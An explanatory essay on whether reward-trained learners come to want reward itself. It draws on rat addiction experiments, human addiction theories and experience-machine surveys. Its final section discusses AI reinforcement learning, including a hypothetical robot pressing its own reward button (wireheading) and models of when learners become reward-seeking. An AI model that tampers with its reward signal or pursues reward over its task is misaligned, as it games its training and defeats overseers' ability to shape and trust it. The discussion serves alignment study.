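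Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, thought that cocaine might have been the wrong drug to use. Cocaine keeps dopamine around for longer but reduces the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases their bursts. The researchers trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine infusions. For some rats, a light or tone came with the reward for ten days, and then a second cue joined it for four days. Afterwards, the rats could press one lever to turn on the second cue and another that did nothing.

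Rats trained with food made 69 per cent of their presses on the lever for the second cue if they had no earlier cue for the food, and 59 per cent if they did, which is the expected blocking. For rats trained with nicotine, the figures were 55 and 57 per cent, so there was no sign of blocking. But 50 per cent would mean no preference, so the nicotine rats had barely learned about the second cue even without an earlier one, which left little learning for an earlier cue to block.

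Redish's supporters rely on a result from the seven blocked rats that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue. These rats made 74 per cent of their presses for the second cue, so they had clearly learned about it. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, treats this as just what his model predicts for the minority of animals that overvalue a drug. That reading seems too generous to the model. The equivalent rats in the food group scored 66 per cent, not much less, and the nicotine rats' score had fallen from 91 per cent for the first cue. With seven animals, a fall of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

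Other tests of the model have had mixed results. It predicts two surges of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug, and researchers have seen both in rats taking cocaine, although in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. *Disordered gambling* describes the results in people as more equivocal. Redish reports an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which rats learned that two levers delivered the same dose of cocaine. The researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results didn't fit that prediction.

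Punishment is a harder problem for the model. If the error can't fall below D, the user learns nothing from a painful shock that comes with the drug, even on the first day. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that real animals respond to punishment early on and stop responding only after long use. Its alternative model gives the brain several levels of control. The drug's value can turn negative at the higher levels while staying positive at the lower ones. Blocking can still occur in this model.

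People can also become addicted without a drug, as they do to gambling, which adds no chemical surge. In a later model by Redish and his colleagues, simulated gamblers learned from their wins in the usual way but treated a loss as a sign that the situation was different this time. Losses then did little to reduce the value of betting, so the gamblers came to overvalue it without any signal added from outside. The model would fit the common finding that problem gamblers had a big win in their past and are good at explaining away their losses.

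The idea of an uncancellable surge therefore seems wrong as a general account of drug learning. It may describe a minority of heavy users, but seven rats are too few to establish that.

### Sweet water, company and alcohol

If rats chose whichever option raised dopamine most, they should rarely prefer another reward to cocaine. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers eight times a day. One lever delivered cocaine intravenously, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats sampled each lever twice before making their choices.

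Of the rats offered both cocaine and saccharin, 94 per cent preferred the saccharin, and the preference appeared by the second day. Thirst doesn't explain it, because rats offered plain water instead of saccharin preferred the cocaine. Nor does a failure to learn what the cocaine lever did, because rats that could get only cocaine came to favour that lever.

The researchers then tried to make the rats prefer cocaine. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions. They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, since cocaine takes about 6 seconds to act, and they quadrupled the number of presses required for each reward. Another group of 11 rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks. Their intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day, and researchers regard this kind of increase as a hallmark of addiction. None of the 11 preferred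 cocaine when saccharin became available. Rats that had just spent an hour giving themselves cocaine also switched to the saccharin lever when it appeared.

As in Shizgal's experiments with sugar, both options produced a reward signal. But increasing the dose sixfold didn't change what the rats chose, even though it must have raised dopamine a good deal. Someone who thinks that rats pursue dopamine could reply that they pursue only quick bursts of it, and that cocaine produces a slower rise. That would reconcile the theory with the result, but it would also mean that cocaine, the standard example of a drug that hijacks the reward signal, isn't a very good source of it.

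These results are puzzling because, in other experiments, rats work harder for cocaine than for saccharin when each successive reward requires more presses than the last. Redish thinks that the two tests involve different decision systems. Pressing one lever repeatedly depends on habit, while choosing between two levers involves comparing what each will bring. Cocaine also makes rats more active, which might add some presses. Under either explanation, a rat's willingness to press a thousand times for cocaine doesn't prove that it wants cocaine more than anything else.

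Rats can also prefer company to drugs. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues introduced a test in which one lever delivers a drug and the other opens a door to another rat. They found that social contact prevented rats from taking methamphetamine and from craving it later. *What does a dollar mean to you?* reports that in Venniro's later work with cocaine, every rat chose company over the drug every time, unless the researchers delayed the meeting for a long time or punished the rat for choosing it.

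According to *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?*, a rat takes more cocaine beside a partner that also has access to it, and less beside a partner that doesn't.

Experiments with alcohol had a very different result. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) offered 32 male rats a choice between alcohol and time with a cagemate. Twenty-eight preferred the alcohol, two preferred the cagemate and two had no clear preference. In a second group, the companion was an unfamiliar rat, and half of the rats had lived alone for at least two weeks beforehand. Isolation made them work about twice as hard for company when nothing else was on offer, but given the choice, both the isolated rats and the others chose alcohol about 96 per cent of the time.

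The researchers then increased the number of presses required for alcohol, while company still required two. The isolated rats began to choose alcohol and company equally often when alcohol required 28 presses. Rats that lived in groups still preferred alcohol at 32 presses, though they often didn't finish a trial.

In the same laboratory's earlier study of more than 600 rats, only about 15 per cent chose alcohol over saccharin, which is a reason to doubt that alcohol captures rats in a way that cocaine doesn't. Ranked together, these results would put saccharin first, then alcohol, then company, then cocaine, which would be a strange order if rats were choosing by how much dopamine each one releases. More likely, no single ranking exists, and the results depend on the strain of rat, how it lives and what the companion is like. Group-housed rats already have plenty of company, so a few more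 seconds of it may be worth very little to them.

### People with something else to choose

Most people who try a drug don't become addicted. According to *Smoking cessation among people with mental illness*, the chance of becoming dependent after using a drug at least once is 32 per cent for tobacco, 23 per cent for heroin, 17 per cent for cocaine, 15 per cent for alcohol and 9 per cent for cannabis. People who try heroin aren't a random sample of the population, so we can't infer from these figures what would happen if everyone tried it.

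Tobacco creates addiction more often than other drugs do, even though nicotine by itself is a weak reward for laboratory animals. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that tobacco's legal status, wide availability, place in society and the cues that surround smoking help to explain this. Whatever the explanation, the drugs that most often create addiction aren't simply the ones with the strongest effect on reward.

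The minority who become addicted may value the drug differently from the rest. Redish describes a small group of rats that choose cocaine over something sweet, and says that the same kind of rat will cross an electrified floor to get the drug. He argues that drug use and addiction are different, and that we shouldn't assume that a theory of one applies to the other.

Even addicted people respond to alternatives. In laboratory experiments, people choosing between cocaine and money take less cocaine when offered more money. Economists describe this with a demand curve, which shows how much of something people buy at each price. The price has to rise much further before an addicted person's consumption drops sharply, but the curve has the same general shape as for other goods.

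Clinics use the same principle in contingency management, in which patients earn vouchers or other rewards for staying off a drug. Redish describes the treatment as a partial success. If his model is right, vouchers should work best early, before the drug's value has grown too large. *What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes combining payments with rewards that matter to the particular patient, such as time with other people, though this is still a hypothesis.

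These results are compatible with a very strong desire for the drug, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it leaves the user unable to do anything else. Similarly, a man who chooses £1,000 over a glass of water may still be thirsty.

### Compulsion, craving, choice or relief

Researchers disagree about why people keep using a drug that is ruining their lives, and the main theories imply different things about what those people want.

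The compulsion theory holds that long use changes the brain until the person no longer chooses whether to take the drug. Jacobin's *We're Thinking About Addiction Entirely Wrong* (2026) traces much of this belief to experiments on isolated rats that had no alternative to cocaine. One version of the theory says that drug use becomes a habit, which the outcome no longer controls. Some animal evidence supports this version, since rats may keep pressing for cocaine or alcohol after researchers have made the drug unpleasant to them.

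Habit alone can't explain addiction in people, though. Redish points out that someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is planning, with the drug as the goal, rather than following a well-practised routine. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021) write in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* that human studies haven't convincingly supported the idea that habit takes over from goal-directed control.

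According to Robinson and Berridge's incentive sensitisation theory, repeated use makes the brain's "wanting" system overreact to the drug and its reminders, whether or not the drug still gives much pleasure. In *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, Holton and Berridge (2014) present the theory as a middle path. They argue that addicted people have little direct control over their dopamine system but may still be able to control how it affects what they do. Similarly, we can't choose what we see, but we can choose how to act on it. A voucher or a friend could therefore still influence whether an addicted person takes the drug.

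Others think that addiction is a choice, although often a bad one. Lewis (2011), in *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"*, reviews the psychologist Gene Heyman's argument for this view. One reason to take it seriously is that drugs pay off quickly and do their damage slowly. People and animals also discount delayed rewards in a way that makes them change their minds. A common formula for this is:

value now = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

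Suppose a drinker's k is 1 per day. A night's drinking is worth 10 to her, but it would spoil a good weekend with her children three days later, which is worth 25. Ten days beforehand, the drinking is worth 10/11, or 0.9, and the weekend 25/14, or 1.8, so she plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, the drinking is worth 10 and the weekend only 25/4, or 6.25, so she drinks. If she discounted by a constant factor γ per day, she would never switch, because both values would rise in the same proportion as time passed.

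Addicted people tend to discount the future especially fast. Redish cites evidence that getting them to imagine future events in detail can slow this discounting and reduce their drug use. The formula also explains why somebody can ask for help on Monday and use drugs again on Friday, even if both desires are real.

The self-medication theory says that people take drugs to relieve problems such as pain, anxiety, loneliness or withdrawal. Isolation and stress make animals take more of several drugs, according to *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*. Nicotine may relieve anxiety and low mood at first, but it makes them more likely once a smoker is dependent.

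Some rats also seem to take cocaine to keep the level of the drug in their bodies above a certain point. A model that Redish discusses, in which the rat presses a lever when the level drops below that point, accurately predicts how the rate of pressing changes with the dose. A rat that wanted as much reward signal as possible would have no reason to stop at a particular level. Redish thinks that the model may describe animals that aren't addicted well, but that those that lose control need a different explanation.

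The philosopher Hanna Pickard adds a reason that has little to do with reward circuits. In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026), she argues that some people keep using drugs, plainly against their own good, partly because they see themselves as addicts. They organise their day around the drug, and most of their friends may use it too. If they stopped, they would lose their place in the world and have no clear idea of who they would be afterwards.

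Pickard's evidence comes mainly from people who quit. The psychologist Robert West asked smokers who had stopped that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers, and half said they were ex-smokers. Six months later, half of that group were still not smoking, while everyone who had called themselves a smoker had started again. The study was informal, and people who found it easier to quit may have been more likely to call themselves ex-smokers. Larger studies also link a non-addict identity with staying off a drug, but Pickard calls this research preliminary. Her suggestion that an addict identity keeps people using goes beyond that evidence.

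These theories can all be true of different people, or of one person at different times. In 2008, Redish and his colleagues argued that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes rather than a single disease. A teenager who smokes because he thinks it looks cool has a mistaken belief, while a lifelong smoker who lights up without noticing has a habit. Their view seems the most sensible conclusion from the evidence, though it makes addiction less useful as an example of any one theory.

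People addicted to drugs rarely want the reward signal itself. They crave a cigarette, a drink or the feeling that heroin gives them. A user who wants only the high, whatever its source, comes closest to wanting the signal. But the high is a feeling, and dopamine and felt pleasure can vary independently, so even this user doesn't necessarily want the signal.

### Turning the reward down on purpose

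Some people deliberately make a drug less rewarding to themselves. Doctors prescribe naltrexone for heroin and alcohol addiction. It blocks opioid receptors, so heroin has little effect and alcohol often gives less pleasure. A drinker may take a tablet before going out because they know it may make drinking less enjoyable.

Newer drugs may do something similar. Semaglutide (Ozempic) imitates the gut hormone GLP-1 and treats diabetes and obesity. *Ozempic-Like Drugs Could Have a Surprising Effect on Alcohol Cravings* (Öz, 2026) reports that some people who take drugs of this kind barely want an alcoholic drink they would normally enjoy. Researchers are interested in semaglutide partly because it may act on the brain's reward system, but how it affects drinking isn't settled.

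The results so far are encouraging but mixed. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a randomised trial in people who wanted treatment for their drinking. The trial missed its main target. Semaglutide didn't reduce how often participants drank or get rid of their cravings in laboratory tests, but they had fewer days of heavy drinking and fewer problems from alcohol.

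In a separate comparison, diabetes patients taking GLP-1 drugs had lower rates of alcohol and drug addiction than similar patients taking other diabetes medicines, according to North Texas e-News' *VA North Texas Health Care System named one of 18 VA sites* (2026). Patients who get different prescriptions may differ in other ways, which is one reason the US Department of Veterans Affairs is running a controlled trial at 18 sites.

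Someone who takes semaglutide for diabetes and loses interest in wine has lost a desire by accident, and we would have to ask whether she misses it. The people in the alcohol trial, by contrast, volunteered because they wanted to drink less. Like the woman with the pain implant who begged for limits on her stimulator, they had a strong desire that they didn't endorse. A learner that wanted the reward signal from alcohol above everything else would have no reason to volunteer.

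Such a person could still be pursuing reward in the long run. Alcohol may be depriving her of sleep, friends and a job, all of which would bring their own rewards, so giving it up might increase her total reward signal. To rule this out, we would need to know whether she would still quit if doing so reduced the total. She might, for instance, keep taking a medicine that dulled her pleasure in food, music and company as well as wine, because it was the only way to stay sober enough to look after her children. The alcohol trials weren't designed to test whether patients would do this.

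## Would people choose an experience machine?

Most people turn down a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences when researchers use the classic wording of the question. The majority shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when researchers ask them to imagine that they are already in the machine or that all their friends have gone in. Even so, the answers are fairly good evidence that most people want something besides feeling good. They are less direct evidence about the reward signal, because the machine supplies experiences, and how felt pleasure relates to the signal is still an open question.

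### Nozick's tank

*The Experience Machine*, a passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a tank in which you float with electrodes attached to your brain. "Superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, you think it is all really happening.

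Nozick rules out some easy reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside to look after them. He sets aside the problem of who will service the machines, and he argues that a few moments of distress beforehand shouldn't deter you from a lifetime of bliss. In his 1989 version, the choice covers the rest of your life, and the machine can add random events in case you would miss uncertainty.

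He expected his readers to refuse, and his argument is short:

1. If we wanted only experiences, we would plug in.
2. We would not plug in.
3. So we want something besides experiences.

Nozick suggests that we want to do things, not merely feel as if we were doing them. He thinks we also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in the machine's tank is neither brave nor cowardly, just an "indeterminate blob". And the tank confines us to a world that other people have made up.

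Nozick then imagines two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine could give you whatever character you wanted, and a result machine could produce any result in the world that you would have achieved. He thinks something would still be missing, because these machines would be living our lives for us.

### What we want and what is good for us

Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The three steps above are instead an argument against *psychological hedonism*, the view that the only things we want for their own sake are our own pleasure and the absence of pain.

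Either view could be true without the other. A mother might believe she would be better off in the machine but stay out to bring up her children. A man might long to plug in even though it would be a terrible mistake.

Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains why it is weak to infer what is good for people from what they want. For example, most people want to be rich, but it doesn't follow that there is anything wrong with not caring about money. The most convincing version of the argument is that people want contact with reality, and the best explanation is that it is good for them. Critics have therefore looked for other explanations, such as biases. We don't need this inference to find out whether people want their own reward signals, so some objections that weaken the case against hedonism about well-being matter much less here.

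The distinction also affects how to read the surveys, because some researchers asked people what they would do, while others asked what would be best for somebody.

### The surveys

Nozick relied on his own intuition and had no data. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), the philosopher Dan Weijers asked 79 people about the 1974 version, and only 16 per cent said they would plug in.

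In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine being told that they had been in a machine all their lives. *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes part of the wording: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." The students could go back to their real life, or stay connected and forget the conversation. De Brigard told one group nothing about their real life, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the students were undergraduates with no background in philosophy.

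Weijers then tried to write a scenario that wouldn't favour either option. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked 82 people what would be the best thing for Boris to do for himself, ignoring the effects on his family and friends.

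In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed one important detail so that Boris would be equally happy in either life and would know this before choosing.

*Experience Machine Experiments*, a conference talk by Weijers (2018), reported two more surveys of American adults. He asked them to imagine being offered, in 2062, a permanent place in a machine with vastly more enjoyable experiences and no health problems. In the second survey, he added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. They would never have contact with these people again, but the machine would supply improved imitations of them.

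| The choice | People asked | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| Already in the machine, really a prisoner | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine, really a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| The 2062 offer | 140 | 42% |
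| The 2062 offer, with family and friends already gone | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard's groups were so small that a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. But the difference between the prisoner-scenario and rich-artist-scenario groups is still far too large to be due to chance.

That difference also shows that people care how pleasant their lives are. Rowland thinks many people hold a mixed view, in which contact with reality is good in itself but enough pleasure outweighs it. This view fits most of the table, where nearly everyone prefers reality when pleasure is equal and the machine when reality means prison.

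The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses Rowland's survey because it didn't let people answer that Boris's two lives were equally good. This seems too harsh. People who saw no difference would have split about evenly between the two boxes, and when Rowland asked the 73 people who chose reality to explain their choice, only one said it made no difference. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

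When both options offer equal pleasure, however, someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters loses nothing by choosing reality, just in case something else does too. Rowland's result is good evidence that people care about something besides pleasure, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

### A preference for the familiar

De Brigard explains his results by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People outside the machine would stay out, and many who imagine being inside would stay in. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) makes the same case and adds that people may be avoiding risk.

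The bias also appears in ordinary life. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent swapped, although they could do so for free. In another study, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Around 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination they supposedly already had, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

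Psychologists often find that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. This could lead even someone who cares only about pleasure to refuse the machine. Suppose her present life will bring her 10 units of pleasure and the machine would bring 18. If she counts the 10 double because she would be losing them, the loss of 20 outweighs the gain of 18, and she refuses. She would accept if the machine brought 25. Nozick's machine offers any experience you like, so loss aversion explains a refusal only by people who think the machine would bring them less than about twice the pleasure of their present lives.

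Weijers's own results suggest that the status quo explains only part of people's reluctance to enter the machine. Between Nozick's offer and the first Boris scenario, support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. Tidying up distracting details accounted for 16 of these, asking about a stranger for another 12, and making neither life the status quo for the last 12. Asking about a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, but it changes the question, since we can think that something would be best for Boris without wanting it ourselves. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr reports that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. He treats such findings as possible signs of bias, but these people may want things for themselves that they don't expect to make them better off.

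Staying with the familiar can also be sensible. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew if they unplugged. Weijers imagines a similar case, in which you leave the machine and meet your real father, but realise after a few conversations that he isn't the man you know as Dad. Many people would want to go back. They would be choosing a simulated father over a real one, which counts against the idea that we care about reality above all. But this hardly makes them pleasure-seekers, because they want a particular person back and wouldn't accept a more entertaining stranger in his place.

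### Doubts about the machine and duties to other people

Some people refuse because they don't believe the machine would work as described. In Weijers's survey, 34 per cent of those who turned down Nozick's machine worried about problems he had ruled out, such as breakdowns or a failure to deliver the promised bliss. In Löhr's study, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored one of the thought experiment's conditions or added something that wasn't in the story, compared with 39 per cent of non-philosophers.

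Disbelief can't explain most of the refusals, though. About 66 of the 79 people in Weijers's survey refused and 13 accepted. Excluding the 34 per cent of refusers who doubted the machine leaves about 44, still more than three-quarters of the remaining sample. Others may have had doubts they didn't mention, but about 31 of those 44 would need to have had them for the majority to disappear.

A few philosophers have the more basic worry that the machine might have to change your mind so much that you no longer existed. It would have to make you forget that you plugged in, and make a person of ordinary talent believe that she writes like Proust. Refusing would then be a way of staying alive. The usual reply is that Nozick means the person in the tank to be you, although his remark that plugging in is "a kind of suicide" weakens this reply.

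Many people refuse to enter the machine for the sake of others. One philosopher in Löhr's study answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Nozick had said that nobody would need looking after, so her answer broke the rules of the thought experiment. It can't be used to test what is good for the person choosing, but it still shows clearly that she wants something other than her own pleasure.

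In Weijers's 2062 surveys, support for the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent when everyone's friends and family had already gone. Some of the increase may come from a wish to avoid loneliness, since real life would be lonelier without them. But the machine was far more enjoyable than real life in both surveys, so a person who cared only about enjoyment would already have accepted it in the first. The additional supporters must also have cared about something else, most likely the friends they would leave behind.

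In the first of these surveys, people who had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to favour the machine, as were people more interested in virtual reality. Weijers warned that these links could be due to chance, because he had tested many possible factors without correcting for multiple comparisons. The link with depression makes sense, since someone who isn't enjoying life gives up less by entering the machine. In *'Experience machines'*, Mousa (2024) predicts that people will care less about whether something is virtual as they get used to the technology. He describes people who already say they are in love with chatbots, though someone who talks to a chatbot in the evening gives up far less than Nozick's machine would require.

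### The thought of it is unpleasant

A psychological hedonist can say that refusing the machine is itself a way of seeking pleasure. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson defend a reply of this kind, and *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a set of lecture notes on their work, lays out the reasoning. On this account, the thought of leaving your family for the machine is painful, while the thought of carrying on as usual is not. You choose the option that is less painful to think about, so you stay out, even though you would have been happier in the machine.

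The lecture notes object that people often put up with something unpleasant for the sake of later pleasure, as when they go to the dentist or board a plane that frightens them to reach a beach. The encyclopedia article replies that plenty of people avoid the dentist and never board the plane, so distress at the thought of plugging in probably explains some of the refusals. But the distress would have to be extremely powerful to outweigh a lifetime of bliss for most people.

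A desire for pleasure alone also doesn't easily explain why the thought of entering the machine hurts, since decades of bliss should delight someone who wanted nothing else. The thought hurts a mother because she imagines her daughter growing up without her, and that is painful only if she cares about her daughter. Her pain seems to come from a desire for something other than pleasure. If so, the pain can't replace that desire as the explanation for her refusal.

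Even if Sober and Wilson are right, their hedonist chooses based on how each idea feels at the moment, not on how much pleasure it would bring later. She would turn down an enormous increase in felt reward as long as the idea of it repelled her. A learner like this is motivated by pleasure and pain but doesn't have pleasure as its goal.

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shaped all our desires, including the desire for a real life. He may be right about where desires come from, but a desire can be for something other than what produced it. A woman who came to love chess because winning felt good may now want to win, and wouldn't accept the feeling of winning as a substitute.

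### Butler's stone

Long before Nozick, in the 1720s, the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued that we would get no enjoyment "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone" if we didn't already have an appetite for food. The pleasure comes from getting what we want, so we must want some things other than pleasure.

Nozick's machine seems to work the same way. It can give you the joy of being loved only because you want somebody to love you and believe that somebody does. If you had only ever cared about pleasure, the machine would have to give you it in some other way.

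Butler's argument doesn't refute psychological hedonism. *Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) sets out the main objection, which comes from Sober. The pleasure of eating follows the desire for food, but an *expectation* of pleasure could come before the desire. You might want food because you expect to enjoy it, and then enjoy it because you wanted it.

The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that a kind act can't please you unless you already want to do it, so you can't look forward to the pleasure until you have the desire. Tilley replies that you could expect to enjoy helping a neighbour because a friend you trust told you that you would, or because it resembles things you have enjoyed. That expectation could then create the desire.

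Tilley thinks the argument does support a more modest conclusion. If Butler is right that some pleasures occur *because* we satisfied a desire, then the desire explains the pleasure, and the fact that we usually feel pleasure when we get what we want is not evidence that we ultimately wanted pleasure. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* reaches a similar conclusion from neuroscience. The brain's systems for wanting and liking overlap, so we usually enjoy getting what we want and easily conclude that enjoyment is all we are after.

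Some pleasures don't fit Butler's pattern. A cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please someone who wasn't hoping for either, and some patients with electrodes felt happy as soon as their doctors changed a setting. A person could discover feelings like these first and come to want them afterwards.

### Pleasure without the belief, and belief without the success

Nozick's machine gives you a great deal of pleasure and many false beliefs. Someone could object to the false beliefs but not to the pleasure.

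In a study published in 2018, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people accepted a short version of Nozick's offer. When they replaced the machine with an "experience pill", 53 per cent accepted. The pill greatly changes how life feels but leaves people in the world and doesn't alter their perception of it. Mousa reports that 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their abilities.

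A pill is also more familiar than a tank and lets people keep their families, so we can't attribute the whole difference to false beliefs. But dislike of the idea of artificial pleasure is evidently not why many people refuse the machine.

Suppose a novelist has been working on a book for six years. One pill would make her feel wonderful for the evening, though she would know that the book wasn't finished. Another would give her exactly as much pleasure by permanently convincing her, falsely, that she had finished it and that the critics loved it. If she wanted only to feel good, she would see the second pill as at least as good as the first, and probably better because it lasts. If she wants to write the book, the second pill is worse, because she would stop working on the book instead of losing just an evening.

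In the 1989 version, Nozick gives a similar example to show that we care about such things on behalf of others. Few parents would want their child to have a happy life in which critics only pretended to admire her work, her husband was secretly unfaithful and her children detested her, even if she never found out.

The novelist can accept the first pill and refuse the second without contradicting herself. She has what Byrnes calls a weak wireheading drive, at least for felt reward, because she likes to feel good when she has to give up little for it, but she doesn't have a strong one. Similarly, refusing Nozick's machine is evidence against a strong drive for felt reward but not against a weak one, because the machine never offers more pleasure with everything else held equal.

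Accepting the machine also doesn't prove that someone has a strong drive for reward. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, points out that Nozick's tank offers a rich life in which you could pursue truth or beauty, or do philosophy. A person might plug in for the adventures. When Inglis offered people pure pleasure with none of this, most rejected it. Pure pleasure is closer to what a rat gets from its lever, and it apparently appeals to people even less than Nozick's machine does.

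The rats, however, had felt the current before they chose it, while everyone in these surveys was imagining a machine that doesn't exist. A person's answer is better evidence of what she wants now than of what she would want after a week in the machine, just as someone who has never taken heroin may misjudge how much she would want a second dose.

None of these offers isolates the reward signal. To isolate it, we would have to offer the novelist a pill that raised the signal without changing how she felt or what she believed. The pill would make her more likely to repeat whatever she did after taking it. She might well take one before writing, to make it more of a habit, but it is hard to see why she would want the pill for its own sake.

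## Why would a learner trained by reward come to want the reward, or not?

Training by reward makes a learner good at getting reward, but it doesn't determine what the learner wants. Some AI researchers think reinforcement mostly creates desires for things in the world, because learners are usually thinking about those things when they act. Others think a capable learner will track what its rewards have in common and pursue that. Both views can be right about learners with different histories.

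### What reward strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner gives the example of getting pizza with your friends after work. The taste triggers a reward signal, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to it. Those were probably that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was nearby and that it was time to take out your wallet. You become more likely to have these thoughts on similar evenings. None of them is about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make you care more about reward.

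If you had walked into the shop thinking that pizza would activate your reward circuits, credit assignment could have strengthened that thought too. After enough such evenings, you might start seeking reward itself. But some of the credit would still go to your thoughts about the shop and the slice.

Reward can strengthen only thoughts that a learner has, so much depends on which thoughts come first. Turner compares early thoughts about reward to thoughts about blue walls. A robot that puts away rubbish in a blue room could in principle come to act for the sake of blue walls, but we have no particular reason to expect it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* presents a simple model in which the solution a learner settles on can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. Turner has since accepted that language models weaken this part of his argument,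 because they have read about reward before anyone trains them with it.

The comparison with blue walls slightly understates the case that a learner would come to want reward. A robot that works in rooms of many colours will often get reward with no blue wall in sight, but the reward signal is there every time. Turner allows for this, saying that if a learner both solves mazes and writes sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen its thoughts about mazes.

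*Physics of RL*, a mathematical model from March 2026, explores when a learner trained by reward would come to want the reward. Its simulated learner can approach each task either by reasoning about what will earn reward or by using a skill specific to the task. An approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and some of that change spreads to similar tasks. Reasoning about reward becomes more common as the tasks become more varied, provided it works better on average than the specific skills and carries over between tasks at least as well. With enough variety, it can take over even if it is very rare at first.

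The first condition is hard to meet, because thinking about reward helps with only some tasks. It helps a student who faces a new examiner every term, since examiners look for different things, but it doesn't help anyone catch a ball or comfort a friend. Under the model, a learner also counts as reward-seeking even if it wants reward only as a means to something else, and the model leaves out the effort of learning each approach. One reader of the model also pointed out that arithmetic carries over well between tasks, though it has nothing to do with reward.

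### Foreseeing what the reward would do

If the robot gets its reward when somebody presses a button, it could learn how the button works and press it itself. Turner thinks it would have no obvious reason to. It cares about putting away rubbish, and it can predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press, until it cared about the button and stopped putting away rubbish. He thinks people usually refuse to wirehead for the same reason. Someone who loves her dog can foresee that she would look after it less well if she cared only about her next dose of a drug.

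*How likely is wireheading* makes a similar argument, which it calls speculative. Some creatures may avoid wireheading because they don't know how, and others because they can see that it would frustrate their present goals. A learner between these two stages is at greater risk, because it can reach its reward button but can't foresee the effects of pressing it. Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can do so, just as you would keep cocaine out of a baby's crib.

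A learner will use foresight to protect only the desires it would mind losing. Byrnes would be happy to find himself preferring strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but not to find that his brain had gradually made him stop loving his children. Trying a pleasant drug for the first time may seem more like the change in ice cream preference. Some people also foresee the consequences but can't act on what they foresee, like a drinker who plans on Monday to stay sober and drinks on Friday.

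Turner accepts that people want reward to some extent. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He says they wouldn't choose this way if they simply aimed for futures in which they had eaten pizza. He regards people's interest in reward as the strongest remaining evidence against his view, and expects intelligent learners to have a secondary desire for reward that is weaker than their main desires.

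That is a significant concession, because Turner's only reason for not calling such people reward optimisers is that he doubts pleasure and the brain's prediction error are the same thing.

### The comparison with natural selection

A common objection is that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, so it should eventually produce a learner that wants reward. Turner replies that, by the same reasoning, natural selection should have produced people who care above all about their genetic fitness, since it kept whatever was best at passing on genes. Instead, it produced people who want sex, friends and children, and who use contraception.

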